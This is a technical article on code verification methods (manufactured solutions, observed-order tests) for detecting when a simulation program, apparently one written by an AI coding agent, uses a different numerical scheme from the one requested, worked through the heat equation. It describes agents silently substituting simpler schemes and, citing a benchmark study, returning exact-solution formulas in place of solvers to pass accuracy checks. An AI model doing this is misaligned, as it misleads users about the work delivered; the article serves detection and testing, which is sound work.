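# Code verification techniques that reveal a substituted numerical method

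## Numerical schemes, their order, and what a substitution looks like

Code verification checks that a simulation program solves its equations correctly and with the accuracy expected of its numerical scheme. A numerical scheme is the rule by which a program replaces a differential equation with arithmetic on a grid and in time steps. Engineers and physicists developed code verification to find programming mistakes, but the same tests can show that a program uses a different scheme from the one requested. This use matters more now that AI agents write simulation programs from requests in plain language. A user who names a scheme may get a simpler one whose output looks right. The change is a substitution if nobody has told the user about it.

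### From an equation to a program

Suppose a user wants to compute how a warm rod cools. The rod runs from x = 0 to x = π, its ends stay at temperature zero, and u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t. The temperature follows the heat equation, u_t = u_xx, which says that the temperature at each point changes at a rate equal to the curvature of the temperature profile there. The user asks an AI agent for a solver that uses Crank–Nicolson in time and second-order central differences in space.

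No program can store the temperature at every point. The solver keeps it only at grid points xⱼ = jΔx, where Δx = π/N and j runs from 0 to N, and only at moments one time step Δt apart. Numerical analysts call this replacement of a continuous equation by a finite set of equations discretisation. Write Uⱼ for the present value at grid point j and Vⱼ for the value one step later. The central difference estimates the curvature from a point and its two neighbours:

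DUⱼ = (Uⱼ₊₁ − 2Uⱼ + Uⱼ₋₁) / Δx²

The curvature changes during the step, so the scheme also has to fix the moment at which to take it. Three common answers appear in the University of Oxford's *1D Parabolic PDEs* (2024). Forward Euler takes the curvature at the start of the step, backward Euler takes it at the end, and Crank–Nicolson averages the two. Here are the update rules for the requested scheme and for two plausible substitutes, with the end values held at zero throughout:

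- Crank–Nicolson: Vⱼ = Uⱼ + (Δt/2)(DUⱼ + DVⱼ)
- Backward Euler: Vⱼ = Uⱼ + Δt DVⱼ
- Heun's method, also called the explicit trapezoidal rule: first Pⱼ = Uⱼ + Δt DUⱼ, then Vⱼ = Uⱼ + (Δt/2)(DUⱼ + DPⱼ)

Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler are implicit schemes, meaning that the unknown new values appear on both sides of the equation, so the program must solve a system of linear equations at every step. Heun's method is explicit. It makes a forward Euler guess P and uses it where Crank–Nicolson has the unknown V, so every new value follows directly from old ones.

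Both substitutes closely resemble the requested code. *Finite-Difference Approximations to the Heat Equation* (Recktenwald, 2004) includes working programs for backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson, which differ by a factor of two in some matrix coefficients and a few extra terms on the right-hand side. Heun's method, also called the explicit trapezoidal rule, shares its averaging formula with the trapezoidal rule behind Crank–Nicolson.

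### Truncation error and formal order

If we insert the exact solution of the heat equation into one of these update rules, the two sides differ slightly. This difference divided by Δt is the truncation error. Süli (2020) calculates it in *Numerical Solution of Differential Equations I* by expanding every term in a Taylor series about the midpoint of the time step.

For Crank–Nicolson the time difference (V − U)/Δt becomes u_t + (Δt²/24)u_ttt, plus smaller terms. The averaged central difference becomes u_xx + (Δx²/12)u_xxxx + (Δt²/8)u_xxtt, again plus smaller terms. Subtract the second from the first. The terms u_t and u_xx cancel, because u solves the heat equation, and for the same reason u_xxtt equals u_ttt. What remains is

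−(Δt²/12)u_ttt − (Δx²/12)u_xxxx.

The formal order of a scheme is the power of Δt or Δx with which its error shrinks in theory. Crank–Nicolson is second order in both, so halving Δt and Δx together reduces the error to about a quarter. Backward Euler takes the curvature at the end of the step, half a step from the midpoint, which leaves an extra, uncancelled term −(Δt/2)u_xxt. It is therefore first order in time, and halving Δt only halves that part of the error.

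Heun's method needs a slightly different argument. If U is the vector of values at the interior grid points, the central difference turns the heat equation into dU/dt = AU, where A is a matrix. Over one step, the exact solution multiplies U by the series I + ΔtA + Δt²A²/2 + Δt³A³/6 + …. Heun's method multiplies U by the sum of the first three terms. The series for Crank–Nicolson begins with the same three terms and first differs from the exact series at the Δt³ term. Each scheme therefore makes an error proportional to Δt³ per step. Covering one unit of time takes 1/Δt steps, so the accumulated error is proportional to Δt² and both schemes are second order.

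A scheme's order describes how fast its error shrinks, but the scheme must be consistent and stable for the error to shrink at all. Roy (2004) defines both properties in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*. A scheme is consistent if its discrete equations approach the original differential equation as Δx and Δt go to zero. It is stable if errors do not grow as the computation proceeds. By Lax's equivalence theorem, a consistent scheme for a well-posed linear problem converges to the true solution exactly when it is stable.

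Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler are stable for the heat equation at any time step. Forward Euler requires Δt ≤ Δx²/2, according to the University of Oxford notes, and Heun's method has the same limit. With 20 grid intervals the limit is about 0.012, so Heun's method needs more than 80 steps to reach t = 1. With 200 intervals it needs more than 8,000. A user may have asked for Crank–Nicolson to avoid this restriction.

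Within that limit, all three schemes converge to the same temperatures, so checking that a program approaches the right answer on finer grids does not reveal which scheme it uses.

### What counts as correct

Whether a good backward Euler solver passes code verification when Crank–Nicolson was requested depends on the definition of code verification. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Dudson, Madsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a purely mathematical check that a program solves the chosen equations correctly and consistently. By that description alone the solver passes, since it does solve the heat equation. The National Academies instead define code verification as determining whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms, and by that definition the solver fails. *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct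 Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on the implementation of the numerical methods. Anyone testing for substitution needs this stricter standard and the name of the requested scheme in writing before the test begins.

Validation and solution verification are related to code verification but serve different purposes. Validation tests whether the equations describe the physical world well enough, usually by comparison with experiments. A backward Euler program with small enough steps can match measurements from a laboratory rod as well as a Crank–Nicolson program can. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular production run. The estimate might be larger for backward Euler, but coarse grids also commonly produce larger errors, so it does not identify the scheme.

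### Five things a substitution can change

The most familiar substitution lowers the order. Using backward Euler in place of Crank–Nicolson does this throughout the computation, but changing the formula at a single boundary can also do it. The University of Oxford notes give an example with a boundary condition that involves the slope of u at one end of a rod. A simple forward difference there has an error proportional to Δx, while a central difference using a fictitious grid point outside the rod has an error proportional to Δx². In the example, this choice sets the convergence rate of the whole solution, even though every interior point uses the same second-order formula.

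Other substitutions, such as Heun's method, change the scheme but keep the order, which makes them harder to find. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, by Salari and Knupp, says that its procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, and its blind tests include kinds of mistake that the procedure cannot expose. A correct program for a different second-order scheme would pass such a test because its order is the expected one. The change can still matter a great deal to the user. *SciML Agents*, by Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025), points out that explicit solvers can become unstable on stiff systems, in which some components decay far faster than the rest, and that a wrong choice of solver can give an invalid result even though the code runs without error. The heat equation on a fine grid is such a system.

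A third possibility is a substitution in the solver inside the scheme. Crank–Nicolson requires solving a linear system but does not prescribe how. Exchanging one exact elimination method for another changes only rounding errors, but stopping an iterative method too early can change the method being computed. Suppose the program starts from the forward Euler guess P, puts it into the right-hand side of the Crank–Nicolson formula, and repeats with the result. After many repetitions the values converge to the Crank–Nicolson solution, provided Δt is below Δx²/2, but after a single pass they are exactly those of Heun's method. Code that contains the Crank–Nicolson formula and a loop labelled as its solver may therefore compute something else. Nonlinear equations create more opportunities for this, because a program may take one linearised step where the scheme calls for iteration until the equations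 hold.

The agent may also keep the scheme but change the model, or a rule that sets one of the model's parameters. If the user specified a conductivity that varies with temperature and the code holds it constant, the solver can converge at second order to the solution of the wrong equation. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) cites a finite-element program that replaced the required plane-stress model, suited to thin plates, with plane strain, suited to long bodies that cannot deform along their length.

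Finally, a program may contain no solver at all. If the rod starts with temperature sin x, the exact solution is e⁻ᵗ sin x, and a program can evaluate that formula or return a stored table. Linghu and Wang found that about one in ten passing runs in their main experiment returned the exact solution in this way. They counted only runs that replaced the whole computation. A program that solved the equation with a different stencil or time integrator from the prescribed one still counted as a valid solver, so their figure does not estimate how often agents swap one scheme for another.

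### Why a good plot and a small error are weak evidence

Roy ranks four ways of assessing a code, from least to most rigorous: expert judgment of the output, measuring the error against a known solution, checking that the error shrinks, and checking that it shrinks at the expected rate.

Plots can fail to reveal even severe numerical errors. Recktenwald ran forward Euler on the heat equation with a time step four times the stability limit. At t = 0.5 the curve was smooth and close to the exact solution, because the instability had not had time to grow. When a similar run continued to t = 1, the oscillations were obvious. The plane-strain program's solution was indistinguishable from the reference at plot scale.

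A number looks more objective than a plot, but one number has the same weakness. Start the rod at sin x, divide it into 20 intervals and run to t = 1. Each scheme then shrinks the sine by a fixed factor per step, which makes the errors easy to calculate. As a percentage of the exact temperature they are:

| Scheme | Formal order in time | Error with Δt = 0.01 | Error with Δt = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
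| Crank–Nicolson | 2 | 0.205% | 0.206% |
| Heun's method | 2 | 0.207% | 0.206% |
| Backward Euler | 1 | 0.703% | 0.405% |
| Forward Euler | 1 | 0.295% | 0.006% |

Every entry would pass a tolerance of one percent, the threshold that Linghu and Wang applied to their manufactured-solution tasks. Crank–Nicolson and Heun's method give nearly identical errors because the error of the central difference in space, about 0.2 percent, is much larger than the error either method adds in time. With the smaller step, forward Euler's error happens to be more than thirty times smaller than the requested scheme's, because its leading errors in time and space have opposite signs and cancel when Δt = Δx²/6, about 0.0041 on this grid. A changed model can also produce an error within the tolerance. For example, a diffusivity half a percent too high in an otherwise perfect solver gives an error of about half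 a percent.

An error figure is more useful when the user knows what it should be. On one grid, Recktenwald measured error norms of 0.024 for forward Euler, 0.027 for backward Euler and 0.0019 for Crank–Nicolson. A user with all three figures would notice if a program delivered as Crank–Nicolson actually used backward Euler. Without the other two figures, a user who saw an error of 0.027 and a curve within a percent or two of the exact one would probably accept the program. An error close to zero may mean that the program evaluated a formula instead of solving the equations, but it can also occur when a real solver uses the same discrete equations as a numerical reference.

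### A mismatch and its cause

A failed test shows that the program's behavior differs from what was expected, but not that any person or agent meant to deceive. Dudson and colleagues tested a multistep time integrator, which uses values from several earlier steps, and measured second order instead of the expected third. Nobody had swapped the integrator, and the most likely cause was that the code used Euler's method at the start of the run to construct the values the scheme needed from two earlier steps.

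The expectation itself can be wrong. One benchmark task by Linghu and Wang showed a source term with the wrong sign, so programs that correctly solved the equation as stated returned the negative of the reference solution. A scorer who looked only at the error would have blamed the programs. In the heat-equation request, a backward Euler result could come from a deliberate shortcut or from typing 1 for ½ in a weighting parameter. The temperatures would be the same either way, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's messages or its record of edits.

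## Building a manufactured solution that exercises the requested scheme

Measuring a solver's error requires an exact solution to compare its output with. The cooling rod has one, e⁻ᵗ sin x, because its equation and starting temperature are unusually simple. If the user asks for a conductivity that varies with temperature, or for a complicated shape, there is usually no such formula. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester chooses a solution first and then adds a source term to the equation so that the chosen solution satisfies it. In the rod example, this term adds or removes heat along the rod so that its temperature follows the chosen solution.

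Roache (2019) explains in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that the chosen temperature does not have to be realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

### The procedure, worked for the rod

The steps below largely follow those in *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Roy, Nelson and colleagues, 2004).

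1. Choose a function: u(x, t) = sin(x) cos(t).
2. Put it into the heat equation. The left side is u_t = −sin(x) sin(t) and the right side is u_xx = −sin(x) cos(t). The two differ, so u does not yet solve the equation.
3. Take the difference as the source term: s = u_t − u_xx = sin(x)(cos t − sin t). The function u is now an exact solution of u_t = u_xx + s.
4. Read the initial and boundary data off the function. The rod starts at sin(x), and both ends stay at zero because sin(0) = sin(π) = 0.
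5. Run the delivered solver on the modified equation, say to t = 1 with 20 grid intervals.
6. Subtract sin(xⱼ) cos(1) from the computed value at each grid point, and condense the differences into one number, usually their root mean square or the largest of them.

The derivation takes two lines here, but a source term for coupled nonlinear equations can fill pages, so testers use symbolic algebra software. In SymPy, the Python library that Dudson and colleagues used alongside Mathematica, the rod's source term is `diff(u, t) - diff(u, x, 2)`. The software can also export the result as code, which removes the risk of a copying mistake.

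The source term has to enter the scheme at the right moment. For Crank–Nicolson it gets the same averaging as the curvature:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + (Δt/2)(DUⱼ + DVⱼ) + (Δt/2)(s(xⱼ, t) + s(xⱼ, t + Δt))

If a tester adds the source term using only its value at the start of each time step, the whole calculation becomes first order in time, and a solver that correctly implements Crank–Nicolson appears to use a substituted method. A similar error can occur in space with finite-element codes. Roache describes a test of a radiation transport code that showed the source term needs the same element weighting as the rest of the equation.

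With everything in place, the errors at t = 1, as a percentage of the exact temperature, are:

| Scheme | Error with Δt = 0.1 | Error with Δt = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| Backward Euler | 4.3% | 0.28% |

With the larger step, backward Euler's error is nearly eighteen times that of Crank–Nicolson, the requested scheme. With the smaller step, the two errors are hard to tell apart, because the central difference's spatial error makes up nearly all of Crank–Nicolson's error and partly cancels backward Euler's error in time. So here too, backward Euler can pass a tolerance check on a single run.

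This limits what some tests of AI agents can show about numerical schemes. *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gave ten manufactured problems to an agent that writes input files for MOOSE, a simulation framework from Idaho National Laboratory. All ten files met the criterion for matching the request, and eight ran and met an accuracy threshold on a single mesh. This is good evidence that the agent set up the right equations in those eight cases, but much weaker evidence about the scheme. Testing the scheme would require runs on several meshes or with several time steps.

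### Where the method came from

Roy and colleagues credit Roache and Steinberg with first proposing, in 1984, to verify codes by combining manufactured solutions with grid refinement. Their program, which generated three-dimensional coordinate transformations, consisted of about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran written by symbolic software. Roache says it would have been impossible to check the code by reading it. The method was therefore used to test machine-written programs from the start, long before language models.

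Oberkampf and Blottner later named the method. Salari and Knupp's 2000 Sandia report worked through detailed examples from fluid dynamics, and they later turned it into a book. Roache explained the idea with simple examples in a 2002 journal article. By Roache's account, acceptance was slow and even senior researchers misunderstood the method, partly because choosing the answer before the problem sounds circular.

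AI systems now do some of this work. The survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that writes symbolic code for manufactured solutions and their source terms and then runs convergence studies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used manufactured solutions to audit a bank of solvers intended for training language models. It derived each source term symbolically and ran every solver on the modified equation.

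### Choosing the function

Almost any function can be made into an exact solution, but many make poor tests. The function should be smooth, because the formal order of a scheme comes from a Taylor series, which requires derivatives. If the chosen temperature has a kink, a correct Crank–Nicolson solver may converge more slowly than second order, and the tester will wrongly suspect that another method was substituted.

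The derivatives in the error terms must also be nonzero. With the source term included, backward Euler's leading time error is proportional to Δt u_tt, and Crank–Nicolson's is proportional to Δt² u_ttt. Suppose the tester picks u = t x(π − x), with source term x(π − x) + 2t. This function is linear in time, so u_tt and u_ttt are both zero, and the central difference is exact for a quadratic in x. Crank–Nicolson, backward Euler, forward Euler and Heun's method all reproduce it exactly, apart from rounding, so the test would pass whichever of them the agent had used.

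With t² in place of t, Crank–Nicolson is still exact, provided that it averages the source term as above, but backward Euler now has an error proportional to Δt. This gives a quick check for whether backward Euler has replaced Crank–Nicolson, but it can't measure the order of accuracy because Crank–Nicolson has no error here. For an order test, sin(x) cos(t) is better because no derivative of a sine or cosine is zero everywhere.

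The function should not vary too sharply either. According to *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (Freno, Carnes and Weirs, 2020), large variations postpone the asymptotic range, in which the leading error term dominates, to very fine meshes. On the 20-interval grid, sin(10x) has only four intervals per wave, so the error measured there would be a poor guide to the order of the scheme.

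The manufactured solution must make every term of the equation affect the result. Roache complains that early accuracy claims for commercial fluid codes rested on simple flows in which the advection terms, which describe how the flow carries things along, were zero, so a wrong advection routine could have gone unnoticed. An equation with a mixed derivative u_xy has the same problem if the tester chooses a function of x plus a function of y, because the mixed derivative of such a sum is always zero, however complicated the two functions are. For a rod whose conductivity depends on temperature, the manufactured temperature must range widely enough that a program that holds the conductivity constant gives a clearly different answer.

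The terms should also be of roughly similar size, or the error in one will hide the error in another. Roache judges that a difference of an order of magnitude does no harm. In their plasma tests, Dudson and colleagues set some diffusion coefficients far higher than a real simulation would use, so that the diffusion terms were large enough to matter. The correctness of the code does not depend on the value of the coefficient, although its stability might.

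Some programs can only handle certain values. If the code takes the square root of a temperature, a negative value will crash it, and sin(x) cos(t) turns negative after t = π/2. Adding a constant, as in 2 + sin(x) cos(t), keeps the temperature positive. The source term for the plain heat equation stays the same, and the temperature at the ends of the rod becomes 2.

Symmetry is easier to overlook. Linghu and Wang examined 90 passing programs whose data flow was too tangled to judge by reading, and found that 28 worked only on problems that shared a special feature with the original task. Eight of these wrote their output in transposed grid order, which made no difference because the data were symmetric in x and y. Another 13 returned the second component of a vector as half the first. These programs did compute their answers, but a less regular function would have exposed the flaw.

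The running example has this weakness too. Applying the central difference to sin(x) at the grid points only multiplies it by a constant, so the computed temperature stays a multiple of sin(x) at every step. A program that updated only the height of the sine would pass. The solution is also symmetric about the middle of the rod, so a program that output the values in reverse order would pass as well. A sum of two waves such as sin(x) cos(t) + ½ sin(2x) cos(3t) removes both problems. Its source term is sin(x)(cos t − sin t) + sin(2x)(2 cos 3t − (3/2) sin 3t). The single sine is reasonable for explaining a result, but the sum is a better choice for accepting a solver.

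### Why a steady solution cannot expose a replaced time integrator

A test that checks only the steady state cannot reveal that backward Euler has been substituted for Crank–Nicolson. A tester in a hurry might write such a test by choosing u = sin(x), with source term s = sin(x), running the solver until the temperatures stop changing, and comparing them with the sine.

To see why, suppose the computed temperatures have settled to values Wⱼ, so that the old and new values in the update rule are equal. Crank–Nicolson then gives

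Wⱼ = Wⱼ + (Δt/2)(DWⱼ + DWⱼ) + Δt sⱼ,

which reduces to DWⱼ = −sⱼ. Backward Euler gives Wⱼ = Wⱼ + Δt(DWⱼ + sⱼ), which reduces to the same equation. The time step has dropped out, and with it every trace of how the program stepped through time. The same values are also a steady state of Heun's method. On 20 intervals all three schemes settle to a sine that is 0.206 percent too high, whatever the time step, as long as the calculation is stable. With twice as many intervals the error falls to a quarter. The tester would report second-order accuracy for a program that contained a first-order time integrator.

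Roy and colleagues verified two flow codes, one that reached its steady state with an explicit four-stage Runge–Kutta method and one that used an implicit factorisation scheme. The tests were designed to measure spatial accuracy, and both codes were second-order in space. The results could not have revealed a swap of one time integrator for the other.

Steady solutions are still useful for testing the spatial part alone. Dudson and colleagues used the steady function 0.9 + 0.9x + 0.2 sin(5x²) for a diffusion equation like the rod's, and measured second-order convergence in space. They started the run from zero instead of from the exact solution because an exact start can hide coding mistakes. Even a program that only returned its initial data would then show zero error. They went on to use time-dependent functions, and tested several time integrators separately on simple equations. Checking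 which time integrator the agent used requires a time-dependent test of this kind.

### Boundary conditions that need their own function

The same manufactured solution often works with several types of boundary condition. The tester supplies the exact temperature at an end if the solver lets the user prescribe it, or the exact slope if the solver takes that instead. For sin(x) cos(t), the slope is cos(t) at x = 0 and −cos(t) at x = π.

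This does not work when the condition is built into the program. An insulated end, for example, requires the slope to be zero at all times, which sin(x) cos(t) violates. In *Code verification of boundary conditions for compressible and incompressible computational fluid dynamics*, Choudhary, Roy and colleagues (2016) discuss a wall along which fluid slides freely. The program forces the velocity perpendicular to the wall to zero, so that component of the manufactured velocity must be zero there too. Supplying exact values at the wall would avoid the conflict but bypass the boundary code that needs testing. For a rod with insulated ends, u = cos(x) cos(t) has zero slope at both ends, and its source term is cos(x)(cos t − sin t).

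A less obvious reason to prefer the cosine is that it can reveal a substituted formula at the boundary. If a program estimates the slope at an end of the rod by a simple forward difference, the error is (Δx/2)u_xx plus smaller terms. For sin(x) cos(t), u_xx is zero at both ends, so the first-order error disappears and the formula passes as second order, even though the same function works well for testing the interior. For cos(x) cos(t), u_xx is largest in magnitude at the ends, and the test shows that the formula is first order.

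Freno, Carnes and Weirs tested a Sandia flow code and found lower-order boundary formulas in it. They recommend looking at the largest error in the domain, since an average over many grid points can dilute a fault at the boundary. Choudhary and colleagues warn that flat boundaries, or boundary cells all of one type, can hide mistakes that a curved boundary with mixed cell types would reveal.

### When the code has no place for a source term

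The simplest way to allow for a manufactured solution is to request the necessary inputs in advance. For example, a request for a Crank–Nicolson solver can specify that the program accept the source term, initial temperature and boundary values as functions. Roache notes that most popular simulation codes already handle source terms. If the delivered code does not, the tester can add the term, but should then check that the modified program gives the same output as the original when the source is zero. Otherwise, the test may verify a program that behaves differently from the one delivered.

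When the tester cannot edit the code because it is proprietary, they can manufacture a coefficient instead of adding a source term. Roache describes an approach by Knupp and Salari for problems with variable coefficients, in which the tester solves for the coefficient that makes the chosen function an exact solution. For example, if the rod's diffusivity is tan(t), then sin(x) cos(t) satisfies u_t = tan(t) u_xx with no source term. The solver must accept a time-dependent diffusivity, and the run must stop before t = π/2, where the tangent becomes infinite.

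Freno, Carnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nonintrusive Manufactured Solutions for Non-Decomposing Ablation in Two Dimensions*, manufactured the boundary data instead. Their problem was a heat shield that wears away as it heats up. They took exact solutions of the heat equation for the interior, then constructed the surface properties, such as the heat transfer coefficient, to fit. The program could read these as ordinary input data. This approach allows less freedom in choosing the solution, but they argue that it still exercises the code's capabilities.

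Another variant saves computing time on fine grids by not running the solver to convergence. In *Code Verification Using the Residual Formulation of the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Burg starts the program from the exact solution and examines only the first iteration's residual, the amount by which the discrete equations fail to balance. Because the starting values are exact, the residual shrinks at the order of the truncation error as the grid is refined. A tester who can call the program's residual routine can also subtract the known source term outside it, so the program doesn't need an input for that term.

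Roache considers this variant helpful for locating mistakes but unconvincing as verification, because the program never produces a solution. His objection is especially strong when the aim is to detect substitutions. The test would miss the program that stops its Crank–Nicolson iteration after one pass, and so computes Heun's method, because the residual routine is correct and the fault is in what the program does with the residual afterwards.

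### When the source term itself is wrong

This test depends on a correct source term. Suppose a tester makes a sign mistake for the rod and supplies sin(x)(cos t + sin t). The exact solution of that problem is sin(x)(sin t + e⁻ᵗ), so at t = 1 even a perfect solver's result differs from the expected answer by about 124 percent. Refining the grid does not remove this difference, because the solver converges to the solution for the incorrect source term.

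Linghu and Wang's benchmark, PDEViBench (November 2026), had a sign error of this kind in its tasks on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency. The task statement gave the equation as −Δu − k²u = f, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each direction and k sets the wavelength. But the agent was given the source term f for Δu + k²u = f. A program that correctly solved the stated equation therefore obtained −u, which differs from u by 2u, a relative error of 2. The two programs that exposed the problem had errors of 2.00027 and 2.00009.

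An experiment that gave agents the exact solution in half of the runs revealed the mistake. On one task, both runs without the exact solution failed and both runs with it passed. The passing programs had solved the equation that the supplied solution satisfied, which was not the one in the task statement, so the accuracy check had rejected the programs that followed the instructions. After Linghu and Wang corrected the sign in the statement, all four runs passed.

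The same error appeared in 18 tasks, ten of them in the main experiment. Two of the 50 runs on those ten tasks passed, and only one of those two solved the problem numerically.

Roache also mentions a smaller fault, in which symbolic software wrote double-precision code with constants accurate only to single precision, corrupting a test's first round of results. He quotes an experienced reviewer, Rider, who calls source terms difficult and prone to error. Roache accepts that they are a burden but thinks the traditional alternatives are more error-prone.

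A basic check of the source term takes a minute and does not involve the solver. It compares the source term with u_t − u_xx at one point, estimating the derivatives of the chosen function by differencing its values over a tiny interval. At x = 1 and t = 0.5, the estimate of u_t − u_xx is 0.335. The correct formula, sin(x)(cos t − sin t), also gives 0.335, while the version with the wrong sign gives 1.142. Reviewers should check a few random points this way before accusing the agent.

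## Measuring the observed order of accuracy

A single run could not distinguish backward Euler from Crank–Nicolson in the rod examples, because either scheme can produce a small error. An observed-order test instead measures how fast the error shrinks as the step size decreases. The tester runs the delivered program several times with successively smaller steps, measures the error each time, and calculates the power of the step size to which the error is roughly proportional. This power, the observed order, should match the formal order of the requested scheme.

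### From errors to an order

Let eⱼ be the computed value minus the exact value at grid point j, and let M be the number of grid points. Testers usually condense these differences into one of two error norms:

E₂ = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + e_M²)/M)

E∞ = the largest |eⱼ|

The first is the root mean square error, and the second, E∞, is the largest error anywhere on the grid. Both are worth calculating. E∞ is better at revealing boundary faults but can need more grids before the result is clear, as Veluri, Roy and Luke (2012) found when they tested the flow code Loci-CHEM in *Comprehensive Code Verification Techniques for Finite Volume CFD Codes*.

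When the step h is small enough, the leading error term dominates and E ≈ Chᵖ. Here h stands for Δx or Δt, p is the order, and C is the error constant. Suppose a coarse run with step h₁ has error E₁, a finer run with step h₂ has error E₂, and r = h₁/h₂ is the refinement ratio. (From here on, subscripts on E number the runs.) Dividing one error by the other gives

E₁/E₂ ≈ Ch₁ᵖ/Ch₂ᵖ = rᵖ,

and taking logarithms gives the observed order:

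p = ln(E₁/E₂) / ln(r)

If the step halves, r = 2, so p = 1 when the error falls by half and p = 2 when it falls to a quarter. Because the constant C cancels, the formula cannot be used to distinguish two schemes of the same order, such as Crank–Nicolson and Heun's method.

Roy notes that refinement ratios as small as 1.1 can work on simple grids. But at that ratio, a first-order error falls by a factor of 1.10 and a second-order error by 1.21, so a small disturbance can make one order look like the other. Halving the step is safer when the runs take little compute.

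Programs that solve for several quantities need a separate p for each. In one of Veluri and colleagues' tests of a turbulence model, the order approached two for every variable except the one that tracks how fast turbulence dissipates, for which it dropped to zero. They traced the problem to one term in one equation, on one type of grid cell.

### Backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson on y' = −y

The time integrators are easiest to compare without a spatial grid. If the rod's initial temperature is sin x, its exact temperature is always a multiple of sin x, and the amplitude y satisfies y' = −y with y(0) = 1. At t = 1, the exact value of y is e⁻¹, or about 0.367879.

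Backward Euler multiplies y by 1/(1 + Δt) at every step. Ten steps of 0.1 give 1/1.1¹⁰ = 0.385543, an error of 0.01766. Twenty steps of 0.05 give an error of 0.00901, so p = ln(0.01766/0.00901)/ln 2 ≈ 0.97. Crank–Nicolson multiplies y by (1 − Δt/2)/(1 + Δt/2). Its errors are 0.000307 and 0.0000767, so p ≈ 2.00. Two more halvings give:

| Steps | Backward Euler error | Order | Crank–Nicolson error | Order |
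|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01766 | – | 0.000307 | – |
| 20 | 0.00901 | 0.971 | 0.0000767 | 2.001 |
| 40 | 0.00455 | 0.985 | 0.0000192 | 2.000 |
| 80 | 0.00229 | 0.993 | 0.00000479 | 2.000 |

If a user asked for Crank–Nicolson and the program gives the left-hand results, the test has exposed a first-order scheme.

Research codes give equally clear results. Burman, Hansbo and Larson (2026), in *Normal Equations and Discrete Energy Structures for High-Order Streamline Diffusion*, solved equations for sound waves with a method that has one weighting parameter, θ. They measured an order of 1.0034 with θ = 1, which gives backward Euler, and 1.9986 with θ = ½, which gives Crank–Nicolson. Dudson and colleagues integrated f' = f from t = 0 to t = 1 and measured orders of 0.995 for Euler's method, 3.00 for a third-order Runge–Kutta method and 3.99 for a fourth-order one.

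If the agent has written the time integrator as a separate function, the tester can call it directly on y' = −y. A pass shows that this function is second order, but only a test of the whole program can show that the rod solver uses it.

### How many runs, and how close to two

Two runs always produce a value of p, even when the errors don't follow Chᵖ, but the formula is only meaningful in the asymptotic range. Two signs of this range are that successive values of p converge and that E/hᵖ approaches a constant. For backward Euler in the table, E/Δt is 0.177, 0.180, 0.182 and 0.183, approaching 0.184. The gap between p and 1 also roughly halves at each refinement, as expected if the next error term is one power of Δt higher.

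At least three runs are therefore necessary, and four or five are better. Roy's worked example used five grids, from 9×9 to 129×129 points. Even then, the order for one of the two codes seemed to level off slightly above two, and Roy thought further refinement would settle the question. The verification page for the open-source flow code SU2, *Method of Manufactured Solutions for Compressible Navier-Stokes*, lists six grids, up to 257×257. Dudson and colleagues' steady diffusion test shows a typical approach to the asymptotic range, with the observed order falling from 2.126 to 2.030, 2.007 and 2.001 as they refined the grid from 8 to 128 points.

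There is no universal tolerance on p. For the Crank–Nicolson request, a margin of 0.1 on the finest pair of runs is reasonable, because the method is second-order and the likely substitute is first-order. All the time integrators that Burman and colleagues tested would pass. The furthest from its formal order was a fifth-order method with an observed order of 4.91.

The trend in p matters too. Suppose a program is second order except for one small first-order term, so its error is Δt² + 0.01Δt. Starting from Δt = 0.1, three halvings give observed orders of 1.87, 1.78 and 1.64. A tester who accepted anything above 1.5 would pass this program, even though its observed order approaches 1 as Δt shrinks. If the observed orders move away from the expected order, the tester should refine further before deciding.

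The expected order may not be a whole number. *FrFNO* (2026) presents a neural network for diffusion equations in which the time derivative has a fractional order α. One scheme in its reference solver has a formal time order of 2 − α, so an observed order of 1.25 would be correct for α = 0.75. The tester should write down the expected order before running any tests.

### How a first-order time scheme can pass

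A solver for the rod makes errors in both space and time. For a scheme with time order q, the total is roughly

E ≈ aΔx² + bΔt^q,

where a and b are constants. The observed order depends on how the tester shrinks the two steps. Bishnu, Petersen and Quaife (2021), in *On the Spatial and Temporal Order of Convergence of Hyperbolic PDEs*, analysed this for equations that describe waves and transport. If Δt and Δx shrink in proportion, they found, the observed order is the lower of the two formal orders. The same rule works for the rod, so halving both steps together reveals backward Euler.

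But many testers shrink Δt with the square of Δx. Backward Euler's time error is then proportional to Δx², just like the spatial error, and the program appears to be second order. The table gives observed orders for the cooling rod, starting from 10 intervals and Δt = 0.1:

| Grid intervals | Backward Euler, Δt ∝ Δx | Backward Euler, Δt ∝ Δx² | Crank–Nicolson, Δt ∝ Δx² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 1.08 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
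| 20 to 40 | 1.04 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| 40 to 80 | 1.02 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

When Δt is reduced in proportion to Δx², backward Euler looks slightly more like a second-order scheme than Crank–Nicolson does. Each time Δx is halved, Crank–Nicolson's time error falls by a factor of 16, so its total error does not fall by a factor of exactly four until the time error is negligible.

Making time errors insignificant next to spatial ones is legitimate when only the spatial order is in question. *A global mass-preserving numerical method for low-Mach-number real-gas flows in closed systems* (2026) did this by using Δt ∝ Δx² on five grids, from 16×16 to 256×256 cells, and found second-order convergence for velocity and temperature. The result supports only the spatial part of the solver, because a first-order time integrator would have given the same order.

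Refining only the time step can also mislead, because the spatial error stays the same. With 20 intervals, halving Δt from 0.001 to 0.0005 gives an observed order of 0.15 for backward Euler and 0.00 for Crank–Nicolson, and neither value is useful for assessing the time integrator.

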